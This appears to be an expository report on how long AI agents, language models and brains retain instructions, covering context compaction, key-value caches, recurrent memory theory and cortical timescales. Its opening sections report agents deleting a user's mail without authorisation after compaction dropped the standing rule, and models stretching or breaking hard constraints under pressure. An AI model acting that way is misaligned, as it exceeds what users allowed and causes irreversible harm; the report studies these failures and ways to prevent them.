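# How long learned systems retain instructions and context

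## Where an agent keeps an instruction and how persistence is measured

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a text and writes a continuation, then the program carries out any action the continuation specifies and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Agents can work on one task for hours. Users usually give them a goal and a few standing rules, such as a spending limit or a folder to leave alone, which are supposed to hold throughout the task. Studying how long the rules hold involves both behaviour and memory, which neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers measure with some of the same mathematics.

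Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent a mailbox, tools to list, read and delete messages, and the job of suggesting deletions under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". The agent, which ran on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, read mail until its history passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The software then replaced the history with a summary, a step called compaction, and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted mail before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. The design follows a real incident, recorded on Willison's weblog (2026), in which an agent began clearing out its user's inbox.

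Only 25 of the 100 summaries still contained the rule, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions came from the 75 that had lost it. Forgetting alone does not seem to explain the deletions, because the other 47 sessions that lost the rule deleted nothing and two that kept it deleted mail. Restating the rule right after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

### From the instruction to the action

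*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index a fixed vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens one at a time. If the new tokens form a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. Because every request carries the whole conversation so far, the server need not store any of it between requests. An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one turn, so the conversation grows towards the limit of the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, including its own output.

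Most current language models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer and every position it computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers. As *InfoFlow KV* (2026) sets out, learned matrices turn each hidden state h into a key and a value:

k = W_K h,  v = W_V h

Another set of learned weights produces a query q. Attention at position t then compares the current query with all the keys up to that point and takes a weighted average of the values:

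y_t = Σ_i w_i v_i,  where w_i = exp(q_t · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j)

Age alone does not reduce a token's weight in this formula, although practical models add information about position, which can. An instruction 100,000 tokens back affects the current output if its keys match the current query well enough to take weight from the 100,000 other tokens.

An ordinary transformer has no separate running memory of its goal. It computes new hidden states for each token, and an instruction affects them only through attention to the text in context. If someone deletes the instruction and the model recomputes those states, any remaining effect comes from what the agent wrote after reading it.

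### The four stores

An agent can keep an instruction in its weights, which change during training but not during ordinary use. A rule stored there outlasts any conversation and doesn't need to be stated in the prompt. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to leave five common ingredients out of its recipes. The prompts never mentioned a ban, yet the share of dishes for which the model avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%.

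Further training can undo such a rule in two stages. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, taught small transformers an artificial grammar, then continued training them on text that used only some of its rules (half in the main experiment). The models soon stopped producing the dropped rules. However, they still treated a dropped rule in their input as equivalent to its surviving synonyms, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how weight changes accumulate. With learning rate η, a steady push moves a weight by an amount proportional to ηt after t steps, whereas random jitter moves it by about η√t. The steady push suppresses the behaviour, and the jitter erases the underlying representation. A learning rate ten times smaller should then delay the suppression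 tenfold and the erasure a hundredfold, and the curves measured at three learning rates fit that scaling. The same order of events occurred in a model that learned English and French and was then trained on English alone.

None of this helps with a rule that a user types in, because the rule reaches the model as text and does not change the weights.

A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. It fills the cache in one pass over the prompt, then adds one entry per layer for each token it generates. Because the cache keeps every entry exactly, it grows with the length of the text. In *State Space Attention* (2026), a transformer with only 367 million parameters needs 6.0 GiB at 64,000 tokens, or roughly 100 kilobytes per token. A design with bounded memory needs a constant 54 MiB.

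The same model could rebuild everything in the cache from the same text, so the cache is not the running memory that a transformer was just said to lack, though it may look like one. *KV-Fold* (2026) describes it as "a structured record of the model's past computation", and *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats it as an exact internal state that, together with the next token, determines the next state. Both descriptions are fair, and both are compatible with rebuilding the cache from text. Replacing a lost cache takes time and money, but no instruction is lost. If the text changes, a provider can reuse the cache only up to the first token that differs, and the model must recompute everything after that point. For practical purposes, an instruction lasts in the cache exactly as long as its text stays in the context.

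**A recurrent state.** Some models replace part or all of the attention with layers that carry a memory of fixed size. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, write the update of such a layer as

S_t = S_{t−1} A_t + v_t B_t

Here S is a fixed-size matrix, A_t controls how much of the old content carries over, and B_t controls how the new token enters. The same operation both writes and erases. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this a "fading" memory, in contrast to the "eidetic" memory of the cache, and they build hybrids of the two. Replacing half the attention layers of a 32-billion-parameter model roughly halved its memory use. How long an instruction survives in the recurrent part depends on A_t and on the amount of later material competing for the same space. Unlike the cache, this state can lose an instruction whose text is still in the context.

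An agent's software stores the conversation as text outside the model and selects which part to send to the model. It may also keep summaries, notes and files. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes how the coding agent Pi shortens a long conversation. Wang and colleagues used Pi's summary prompt in the inbox test. Pi keeps about the last 20,000 tokens word for word and has a model summarise everything older under headings that include the goal, progress and key decisions. A rule from the older part survives only if the model writes it into the summary. In Codex, the compacted history includes an encrypted item, so a user can't check whether a rule is still there just by reading the history.

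Files last longer if something loads them again. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the software reloads the instruction file at a project's root after compaction. Rules that it loaded only because the agent opened a matching file go into the summary with everything else. The software also re-reads up to five recently modified files, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. Between compactions, the agent works from the copy of the instruction file it read at the start, because the software does not re-read the file from disk on each turn, according to an Anthropic support page. Current Claude models accept a million tokens, which delays compaction but does not change what it does.

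An agent can lose its rules more easily than its work, because the work tends to be saved on disk while the rules often exist only in the conversation. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) followed agents through programming tasks that came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents could recover their progress by re-reading their files, but no file contained the rules.

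Even when the software reliably reloads an instruction file, the model may not follow it. Anthropic calls its instruction files "context, not enforced configuration" and tells users who need a guarantee to install a hook, which is ordinary code that blocks an action regardless of what the model outputs.

### Measuring persistence

In the cache an instruction is either wholly there or gone. Recurrent states fade by degrees, and so does the activity of brains and of networks generally, which calls for a measure of how fast. The usual one is autocorrelation, the average similarity between a signal and the same signal some time later. For a language model, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, define it at layer ℓ and a lag of n tokens as

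c_ℓ(n) = E[φ_{T−n} · φ_T]

where φ is the hidden state, shifted and rescaled so that its mean is zero and its average squared length is one. The value is 1 at lag zero and falls to 0 once the two states have nothing in common beyond chance.

A signal that loses the same fraction of itself at every step decays exponentially, and the fraction left after n steps is c(n) = e^(−n/τ). The time constant τ is the number of steps after which 1/e of the signal, about 37%, remains. The half-life is the number of steps after which half remains, and it equals τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ.

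If a recurrent state multiplies its old contents by 0.999 at each token, an instruction's trace shrinks to 0.999^n of its original strength after n tokens. The time constant is −1/ln 0.999, or about 1,000 tokens, and the half-life is about 693 tokens. After the 100,000 tokens of the inbox test, about 10^−44 of the trace would remain. To keep half of the trace that long, the state would have to retain 0.999993 of its contents at each token.

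In power-law decay, c(n) is proportional to n^(−α) for some exponent α. Each doubling of the lag n reduces c(n) by the same fraction, so the curve drops quickly at first and then flattens.

| Lag in tokens | Exponential, 0.999 per token | Power law, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | about 10^−44 | 0.003 |

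An exponential curve can be far above a power law at 100 tokens and far below it at 10,000. Which form appears depends in part on the material. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that a Markov process, whose next state depends only on its present one, gives exponential decay, while power laws are typical of hierarchical structure, such as sentences nested in paragraphs and chapters. A power law has no single time constant, so fitting an exponential to it gives a value that mostly reflects the range of lags in the fit.

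There are other ways to be misled. Zeraati, Levina and colleagues (2024), in *Neural timescales from a computational perspective*, point out that some researchers fit a curve while others read off the lag at which autocorrelation reaches 1/e or one half, and that these methods can disagree on the same data. They also separate the time constant built into a single unit from the persistence that an observer measures, because units in a network keep one another going. In a linear network, a pattern of activity whose eigenvalue has real part −0.01 lasts 100 times as long as the time constant of the units that carry it. This report calls the built-in figure the intrinsic timescale and the measured one the effective timescale. (In work on the cortex, "intrinsic timescale" means the measured persistence of spontaneous activity.)

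The autocorrelation of a model's activity does not measure its memory for instructions. A model that reads a long document on tax law will show slowly changing activity because the subject stays the same. Its activity may also change completely from one page to the next while an instruction remains intact in the cache.

### Stored, represented and obeyed

An instruction is stored if one of the four stores still contains it, represented if the model's current hidden states encode it, and obeyed if the agent's behaviour matches it. An instruction can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A researcher can check whether it is stored by reading the summary or the file. Checking whether it is represented usually takes a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the hidden states, and checking whether it is obeyed takes observation of what the agent does.

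In 47 of the inbox sessions, the agent lost the rule but deleted nothing. Good behaviour there is not evidence of memory, since an agent may leave mail alone for other reasons. The same group's multiple-choice tests give an idea of how often a model complies without an instruction. When the history contained no constraint, gpt-oss-120b picked the compliant one of two answers 46% to 51% of the time.

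A model can fail to follow an instruction without having forgotten it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with hard constraints, then pressed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or more elaborate. The briefs stayed in context, and the models restated them with about 97% accuracy when asked. Yet with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs that combined a correct restatement with a stretched or broken constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. The exact rates therefore depend heavily on the judge, and most of the failures Opus found were stretches rather than outright breaches.

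Representation is the hardest of the three to isolate. In principle it can lapse harmlessly. While an agent reads a spreadsheet, its hidden states may carry no trace of a rule about sending email, but when it drafts a message, attention retrieves the rule from the cache and the agent complies. Agarwal's recipe model seems to show a more lasting lapse. After training it avoided the five ingredients but named fewer of them when asked what it would avoid, at most 0.16 out of five on average against 0.48 before training. Its hidden states may still have carried the rule it failed to report, and Agarwal's probes do not settle whether they did. The best probe predicted which ingredients the model would omit only 6.4 percentage points better than each ingredient's average rate did. But the recipes behind that score omitted garlic just 19% of the time, so they cannot have come from a model that avoids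 all five ingredients in nine dishes out of ten.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2026 work on Claude models, reports that most of them represented a concept above baseline even when told not to think about it. When told to think about a concept, Claude Opus 4.1 represented it in its middle layers but no longer in its last, so whether a concept appears to be represented can depend on the layer examined. A probe can also detect something other than what it is meant to measure. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but the three sets of problems differed in format, which accounted for the whole result. Interventions on the model found no functional link between the pattern the probe detected and the model's reasoning.

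## What theory says about size, architecture and memory

An old instruction can affect an agent's behaviour only if some trace of it reaches the model's current computation. Linear recurrent networks are the easiest case for working out how long a trace can last and how much else the same memory can hold. They are far simpler than language models, but they have the same kind of fixed-size memory as the recurrent layers in hybrid models.

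### Decay in a linear network

A linear recurrent network of N units has a state x of N numbers, which it updates at each step by the rule

x_t = W x_{t−1} + v s_t

Here s_t is the new input, v sets how strongly the input drives each unit, and the matrix W contains the connections between units. Some patterns of activity keep their shape when W acts on them and change only in size. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of W, and the factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue λ. If an instruction leaves a trace of size a along an eigenvector, W multiplies the trace by λ at every step, so after n steps its size is

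a|λ|^n = a e^(−n/τ),  where τ = −1/ln|λ|

An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a time constant of 9.5 steps, compared with about 1,000 for 0.999. If the eigenvalue is above 1, activity grows without limit. The number of units does not appear in the formula, so ten units with an eigenvalue of 0.999 will retain information longer than 10,000 units whose largest eigenvalue is 0.9.

In a nonlinear network, eigenvalues describe behavior only near one particular state. Zeraati and colleagues point out that changing the level of input can move such a network to a state with different timescales, so the network may have no single time constant.

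### How much a fixed state can hold

In 2002 Herbert Jaeger proposed a way to measure how much of its past a network retains. One feeds it a stream of independent random numbers, then tries to reconstruct the input from k steps ago as a weighted sum of the current state. The capacity at lag k is the share of the input's variance that the best reconstruction recovers, and the memory capacity MC is the sum over all lags. As Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, set out, independent inputs always give

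1 ≤ MC ≤ N

A single unit illustrates the bound. If x_t = λx_{t−1} + s_t, the capacity at lag k is (1 − λ²)λ^(2k), which sums to exactly 1 for every stable λ. With λ = 0.9, the unit retains 19% of the variance of the latest input and almost nothing from 100 steps back. With λ = 0.999, it retains 0.16% from 100 steps back, but only 0.2% of the latest input. Slower decay spreads the same capacity over more inputs, which interfere with one another. A chain of N units that pass their values along reaches the upper limit because it holds the last N inputs perfectly and nothing older.

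Linear networks with random weights almost always reach a capacity of N in theory, although *Memory of Recurrent Networks* points to many published measurements that do not match the theorem. Ballarin and colleagues proved that the same random nonlinear network can have a capacity of 1 or N depending only on the scale of its input. Large inputs drive every unit to its maximum or minimum, so the state reflects only the latest input, whereas small inputs keep the units in their linear range. They conclude that the measure has "no practical value" for comparing networks, but N is still an upper bound on capacity.

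Jaeger's measure also counts traces that would be too faint to read in practice. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) therefore added noise at every step. In their set-up, which *Information spectra and optimal background states for dynamical networks* summarises, a pulse enters a linear network and leaves a memory trace. Fisher information measures how precisely an observer could infer the pulse's size from the later state. Take a chain in which each unit multiplies the signal by a gain g, passes it on and adds a fixed amount of noise. Relative to its starting value, the information left after k steps is

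J(k) = g^(2k) / (1 + g² + … + g^(2k))

If the gain is below 1, the total of J(k) over all steps stays bounded however long the chain is. If the gain is exactly 1, J(k) = 1/(k + 1), so the total grows as the logarithm of N, the number of units, and reaches only 7.5 for 1,000 units. If the gain is above 1, the chain amplifies the signal before most of the noise enters, and the total grows in proportion to N. Slides by Ganguli list the same three regimes.

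Amplification has a practical limit. With a gain of 1.1, a chain of 1,000 units would reach a total of about 175, but it would have to enlarge the pulse by a factor of about 10^41. Ganguli and colleagues found that when units saturate, capacity is at most on the order of √N for N units, or roughly 32 for 1,000. Reaching even that limit requires a network that spreads the signal across more and more units so that none saturates. Networks whose eigenvectors all lie at right angles to one another cannot amplify, and their total stays at 1 whatever their size. Adding units therefore increases memory in the presence of noise only if the units are connected in a suitable way.

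### Why long dependencies are hard to learn

A network that could hold an instruction for 1,000 steps may never learn to do so. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how much a small change now would alter a later error. In the one-unit network, a small change to the state is multiplied by λ^n after n steps. With λ = 0.9 and n = 100, that factor is about 0.00003, so an error caused by forgetting something 100 steps earlier produces almost no correction. This is called a vanishing gradient. With λ = 1.1, the factor is nearly 14,000 and training becomes unstable. *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018) describes the vanishing gradient as the drawback of stability.

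Gates are the standard remedy, and Tallec and Ollivier derived them from a requirement about time. A network should be able to handle a slowed-down copy of its data as well as the original. Ordinary recurrent networks can't, and inserting a few blanks between inputs can make an easy task impossible for them to learn. Working through the requirement leads to the update

h_{t+1} = (1 − g_t) h_t + g_t · (new content)

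where the gate g_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input. The network retains what it has for roughly 1/g_t steps. A gate near zero preserves old content and also keeps new content out, which the single linear unit could not do.

Tallec and Ollivier tested this on a task in which networks of 64 units had to output the previous character of a random sequence. They stretched the sequence by repeating its characters. Units with one fixed, learned rate solved the task when every character was repeated the same number of times, but not when the number varied. Gated units solved both versions.

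The starting value of a gate depends on a parameter called its bias. The forget gate controls how much old content stays, and a bias of ln(T − 1) gives it a forgetting time of T steps. The usual values of 1 and 2 give forgetting times of only 3.7 and 8.4 steps, while 1,000 steps requires a bias of 6.9. Tallec and Ollivier's "chrono initialisation" draws each unit's forgetting time at random from a range that extends to the longest dependency expected in the data.

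In one test, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs, a common gated design) had to reproduce ten characters after a delay of 500 or 2,000 steps. With the usual bias of 1, they scored no better than a model with no memory. With chrono initialisation, networks of the same size (128 units) did better. Chrono initialisation also made LSTMs learn seven times faster on a task that involved adding two marked numbers from a sequence of 750. On ordinary text, it improved a compression measure only slightly, from 1.38 to 1.37 (lower is better). Tallec and Ollivier suspect the gain was small because short dependencies dominate when a model predicts the next character.

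*Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the method severely over-emphasises long dependencies unless the user controls the maximum time carefully. A gate that works at one timescale also does not necessarily work at another. When Tallec and Ollivier trained networks on stretches of up to 50 and tested them on stretches ten times longer, accuracy fell from 100% to around 75%. The thesis *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) addresses the related problem of changing a network's timescale after training, for which the gate biases are the natural parameters to adjust.

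### Power laws from exponentials

Initialising gates at many different timescales suits language, because dependence in text has no single range. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) measured the mutual information between pairs of tokens (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) in books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia, and found that it fell as a power of the distance between the tokens.

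A linear state can produce only exponentials, but a mixture of them can come close to a power law. The exact relation is

n^(−α) = (1/Γ(α)) ∫₀^∞ s^(α−1) e^(−sn) ds

where s is a decay rate, the inverse of a time constant, and Γ(α) is a number that depends only on α. Replacing the integral with a sum over time constants τ_k that each exceed the last by the same factor gives

n^(−α) ≈ c Σ_k τ_k^(−α) e^(−n/τ_k)

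For α = 0.5, a sum of eight terms with time constants of 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 10 million tokens stays within 8% of the true power law at every lag from 1 to 100,000 tokens. The constant c is about 1.3, and each weight is about a third of the one before. As the lag grows, the fast terms decay and the slower terms, which have smaller weights, make up most of the sum. Units that all had the same time constant could not match the power law over this range, however many there were.

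Zeraati and colleagues cite work that gave LSTM units a range of timescales matched to the power law of language. This improved language modelling, especially for long-range dependencies.

Those statistics describe how much one stretch of ordinary text reveals about another, but a standing rule, such as a spending limit, matters as much in the fifth hour of a task as in the first. A network tuned to how quickly text loses relevance on average will give an old rule little weight, unless training also teaches it to recognise rules and close its gates after storing them, so that later input doesn't overwrite them.

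### How fast the state must grow

Chen and colleagues argue that the mutual information between the first and second halves of a text, rather than dependence between single tokens, is the right guide to how much memory a model needs. They propose that it grows as L^β, where L is the length of the text. The true probabilities of English text are unknown, so they estimated them with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model. The resulting estimates of mutual information followed a power law over thousands of tokens. For unequal splits, the fitted β ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.83, depending on the corpus, the split and the estimator. Chen and colleagues think these values are too low, because even a good model misses some long-range structure. DeepSeek V3 and the smaller Llama 3.1 70B gave lower estimates for long texts.

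The step from text to models is short. Everything a model knows about the first half when it predicts the second must pass through its stored state, which means the key-value cache in a transformer and the recurrent state in a recurrent model. A state of d numbers at finite precision holds at most a fixed number of bits per number, so

information captured ≤ C·d + log M

where C is a constant and M is the vocabulary size. (The last term is for the current token.) To capture all the dependence in longer and longer texts, the state must grow at least as fast as L^β. With β = 0.7, a text ten times as long needs a state five times as large. A transformer's cache grows in proportion to L and meets the condition automatically. A recurrent model of fixed size eventually fails it.

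Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on 4,096-token texts from books. GPT-2, a transformer with 125 million parameters, and Mamba, a recurrent model with 130 million, predicted the early parts of the texts about equally well, but GPT-2 predicted the later parts better. A GPT-2 with 355 million parameters did worse than a Mamba with 790 million at first but caught up later in the texts. A model must meet the condition to capture all the dependence, but meeting it does not guarantee a good model. Chen and colleagues also warn against concluding that Mamba is worse overall, since a larger Mamba can still take less computation to run than a smaller transformer.

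In one of their toy examples, every token in a text is identical to the first. Two tokens a million places apart are then perfectly dependent, but the two halves of the text share only one token's worth of information, which a tiny state can carry. A standing instruction is more like this example than like a novel, because it applies over a very long span but contains very little information. The growth law for whole texts is therefore little help in predicting whether a model will lose the instruction.

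### The impossibility triangle

In *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, Zhou (2026) studies the recall of separate facts. The input contains n random key-value pairs scattered among filler, followed by a query for one key's value. Zhou proves that if a model's computation per token and state size don't grow with the length of the text, the number of pairs it can accurately recall can't grow in proportion to that length.

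The proof counts bits. Recalling a value from a vocabulary of V symbols with error rate ε requires at least (1 − ε)log₂V − 1 bits about that value in the state. The values are independent, so the requirements add up, and a state of q bits can support at most

n* ≤ q / ((1 − ε)log₂V − 1)

pairs. The model must process the text in order and cannot use infinitely precise numbers to hide extra information. The theorem as stated covers any accuracy better than chance, which is too broad, because the denominator can turn negative when accuracy is low. At the 90% accuracy in Zhou's experiments, the bound holds.

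A design can meet two of the requirements by relaxing the third. A table that stores every pair needs a constant amount of computation per lookup, but it keeps growing. A model with a small state can re-read the original text for each query, which takes more computation as the text grows. An agent that reloads an instruction file does much the same, since the file sits outside the model's state. Zhou sorts 52 published designs by which requirements they meet and finds none that meets all three.

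The experiments used very small models with 64 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32, and most had two layers. Zhou trained a new model for each setting and counted how many pairs it could recall with at least 90% accuracy.

| Model | State, 32 tokens (bits) | Pairs recalled, 32 tokens | Pairs recalled, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 262,144 | 10 (most tested) | 16 |
| Gated linear attention | 65,536 | 9 | 4 |
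| Linear transformer | 65,536 | 3 | 1 |
| Mamba, smaller state | 65,536 | 1 | 1 |
| Mamba, larger state | 262,144 | 1 | not reported |

The formula gives a limit of about 18,700 pairs for a state of 65,536 bits. The recurrent models recalled between one and nine pairs, so the storage limit cannot explain their failure. Quadrupling Mamba's state to match the transformer's cache in bits did not change its recall. How the models wrote to their state and read from it mattered far more than its size. In a separate four-layer model, replacing one Mamba layer with attention raised recall from one pair to seven, and replacing two raised it to ten. These results come from toy models, and larger trained models may use their state much better.

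### Sharing attention

A transformer keeps the exact keys and values of an instruction, so the question becomes how much weight attention gives them. Suppose an instruction has m tokens, the context contains n other tokens, and each instruction token scores Δ higher than each of the others. From the attention formula, the instruction's share of the weight is

share = m e^Δ / (m e^Δ + n)

An advantage of 3 multiplies a token's weight by about 20, so 100 instruction tokens carry as much weight as 2,000 others. The table shows how their share falls as the context grows, and the advantage needed to restore it to half.

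| Other tokens | Share with an advantage of 3 | Advantage needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 17% | 4.6 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 9.2 |

The instruction's share of attention falls almost in proportion to the increase in context length, but the score advantage needed to restore it rises by only 2.3 for each tenfold increase, which a model could learn. Transformers have many attention heads, each with its own queries and keys, and one head that scores instructions well above other tokens may be enough even if the rest give them little weight. Real scores also vary from token to token, so a few distracting tokens with high scores can take more weight than thousands of irrelevant ones.

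The scaling of attention scores also affects these figures. Standard attention divides each product of query and key by the square root of the head's dimension, so in a head with 128 dimensions, an advantage of 6.9 after scaling requires a difference of about 78 before scaling. A design could instead multiply scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. If that factor left the advantage at 3 among 2,000 tokens, the advantage would rise to 4.5 among 100,000, and the share of attention would be about 9% instead of 2%.

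An instruction that receives a small share of attention can still have a large effect, because the other tokens' values largely cancel when attention averages them if they point in random directions. If the instruction's values all point the same way and every value has the same length, the ratio of the instruction's contribution to what remains of the others is m e^Δ/√n. This is about 45 among 2,000 tokens and about 6 among 100,000. Tokens in a real document are related, so their values cancel less completely and the true ratio is probably lower. The calculation shows how a long context could weaken an instruction, but not how often an agent will break one.

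### What could make a short instruction fail

With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token takes at most 17.6 bits to store, so a 100-token instruction needs at most about 1,800 bits. Even the smaller Mamba state in Zhou's experiments could hold 37 such instructions if it held nothing else. The essential part of a rule like "don't delete anything" needs far fewer bits. Capacity bounds therefore do not predict that a model will lose a short instruction, but they do predict that a state of fixed size must lose something once the text is long enough.

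Decay could remove the instruction if the gates leak a little at every token. The loss should then depend mainly on how many tokens have passed, and a larger state with the same gates should not delay it. Interference occurs when later content overwrites or blurs the instruction. In this case, the loss should depend on what the agent has read, with similar or competing instructions doing more damage than the same amount of filler, and a larger state could help. Neither process changes an exact copy in a transformer's cache, but the model may still fail to read that copy when it chooses an action.

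Asking the model to restate the rule can help to separate these cases. If it answers correctly, the rule is still available and the fault lies in how the model retrieves or uses it. Kruthof's models could usually restate their constraints even when they had stretched or broken them, so lost storage cannot account for most of those failures. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the information may be intact in a form that the question fails to retrieve.

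These results do not link how long a model retains an instruction to its number of parameters. A larger recurrent model usually has a larger state, and a larger transformer has more heads that might specialise in instructions, but in both cases whether the model uses the extra capacity to retain instructions depends on training.

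## Recordings of how long brain activity persists

In the linear networks of the last section, persistence depended on the strength and pattern of the connections between units, and adding units helped only under some conditions. Brains have far more complicated units, and neuroscientists can record how long activity lasts in different parts of them. They can also compare species with brains of very different sizes. A human brain, for example, has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Most of the recordings measure the persistence of activity in general, and only some test whether it helps an animal hold a particular piece of information.

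### Estimating a timescale from spikes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Cavanagh, Hunt and Kennerley (2020), in *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations*, describe the usual way to estimate how long a neuron's activity persists. A researcher records the neuron during many repetitions of a quiet period, such as the second before each trial of a task, while a monkey looks at a dot and waits. The researcher divides this period into bins of 50 ms and counts the spikes in each. If the neuron fires more than usual in the first bin on some trials, and tends to fire more in the fourth bin on the same trials, some of its activity has lasted 150 ms. The correlation between bins i and j is

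R(i, j) = Cov(N_i, N_j) / √(Var(N_i) Var(N_j))

where N_i is the number of spikes in bin i, and the covariance and variances run across trials. The covariance uses deviations from each bin's own mean, so a rise in firing that happens on every trial does not count as persistence. Averaging all pairs of bins with the same separation t gives a curve, to which the researcher fits

R(t) = A (e^(−t/τ) + B)

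The fitted time constant τ is the intrinsic timescale. A sets the height of the curve, and B accounts for fluctuations too slow to fade within the quiet period.

Measured timescales can depend on both the fit and the type of recording. According to *Signatures of hierarchical temporal processing in the mouse visual system*, timescales in mice rise from lower to higher visual areas if the fit includes lags of more than a second, but this pattern disappears if the fit stops earlier. *Neuronal timescales are functionally dynamic and shaped by cortical microarchitecture* reports that timescales from electrodes on and in the human brain are about ten times shorter than those from spikes. Comparisons between areas are therefore safest when all the timescales are measured and fitted the same way.

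### From sensory to frontal cortex

In 2014 John Murray and colleagues applied the spike-count method to recordings that six research groups had made in 26 monkeys. In each group's data, they fitted one timescale to all the neurons from an area, so areas that several groups recorded have a range of timescales.

| Area of cortex | Main role | Intrinsic timescale (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle temporal | Visual motion | 64–77 |
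| Primary somatosensory | Touch | 65 |
| Secondary somatosensory | Touch | 149 |
| Lateral intraparietal | Visual attention and eye movements | 91–138 |
| Lateral prefrontal | Working memory and planning | 127–195 |
| Orbitofrontal | Value of options | 176–188 |
| Anterior cingulate | Monitoring of outcomes | 257–340 |

The order closely follows the anatomical hierarchy, which anatomists work out from the layers of cortex that long-range connections link. Murray and colleagues suggested that the longer timescales could come from slower synapses, or from stronger excitation among neighbouring neurons, which would partly cancel the natural leak of activity. A large network model with measured wiring reproduces the order. In *Hierarchical gradients of multiple timescales in the mammalian forebrain*, Song, Shin and colleagues describe the same rise in timescales from sensory to association areas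 in rodents. *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation* reports it in an anaesthetised marmoset.

A single number per area leaves out a great deal of variation among neurons. Cavanagh and colleagues report that when researchers fitted timescales to individual neurons, every area they examined contained both fast and slow ones. Even the anterior cingulate cortex, at the top of the table, has many neurons with short timescales.

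### How far back an input still matters

An intrinsic timescale describes activity without any particular input, while an integration window is how far back an input can lie and still change the present response. In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues measured this window in people, as researchers have since done in language models. The participants lay in a brain scanner and listened to a seven-minute story played forwards, backwards and in three scrambled versions, which shuffled its words (0.7 seconds long on average), sentences (7.7 seconds) or paragraphs (38 seconds).

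Lerner and colleagues then compared how each region's response changed over time in people who had heard the same version. If a region responds only to the current sound, its response should change in the same way in all of them, however scrambled the story is, but if it builds on earlier sentences, their responses should stop matching when the order no longer makes sense.

Early auditory cortex responded consistently even to the backward story. Regions next to it did so only when words or sentences were intact. The temporal-parietal junction and the precuneus, which are much further from the sensory input, needed intact paragraphs, and the medial prefrontal cortex responded consistently only to the whole story. Scrambling did not reduce the size of the fluctuations in any of these regions, so weaker activity does not explain the inconsistent responses in the higher regions.

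The story experiment gives only a range for each window. A region that needs whole paragraphs rather than single sentences has a window between about 8 and 38 seconds. Hasson and colleagues had earlier played silent films forwards, backwards and in scrambled pieces, and *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008) gives windows of about 12 seconds for the precuneus and about 36 seconds for the temporal-parietal junction. Lerner and colleagues expect windows to depend more on the amount of information than on elapsed time, because speech at a third of its normal speed is still easy to understand. Tallec and Ollivier derived gates for artificial networks from a similar requirement that the network tolerate changes in speed.

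These windows are about 100 times as long as the timescales in Murray's table. Part of the difference may come from the scanner, which tracks slow changes in blood oxygen across many thousands of neurons. But an input can affect a response 30 seconds later even if no activity lasts that long, because the input may have changed the connections between neurons or the listener may recall it. The scrambling experiments show that earlier input affects the response, but not how the brain retained it.

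### Whether slow neurons hold information better

Cirillo, Fascianelli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Intrinsic Timescales in the Macaque Dorsal Premotor Cortex*, tested whether a neuron's timescale at rest predicts how well it holds information during a task. Two monkeys chose between two targets on a screen and had to reject the one they had chosen on the previous trial. Cirillo and colleagues measured each neuron's timescale before the targets appeared, then measured how well its firing distinguished right-target choices from left-target choices during a delay, 400 to 800 ms after the targets appeared.

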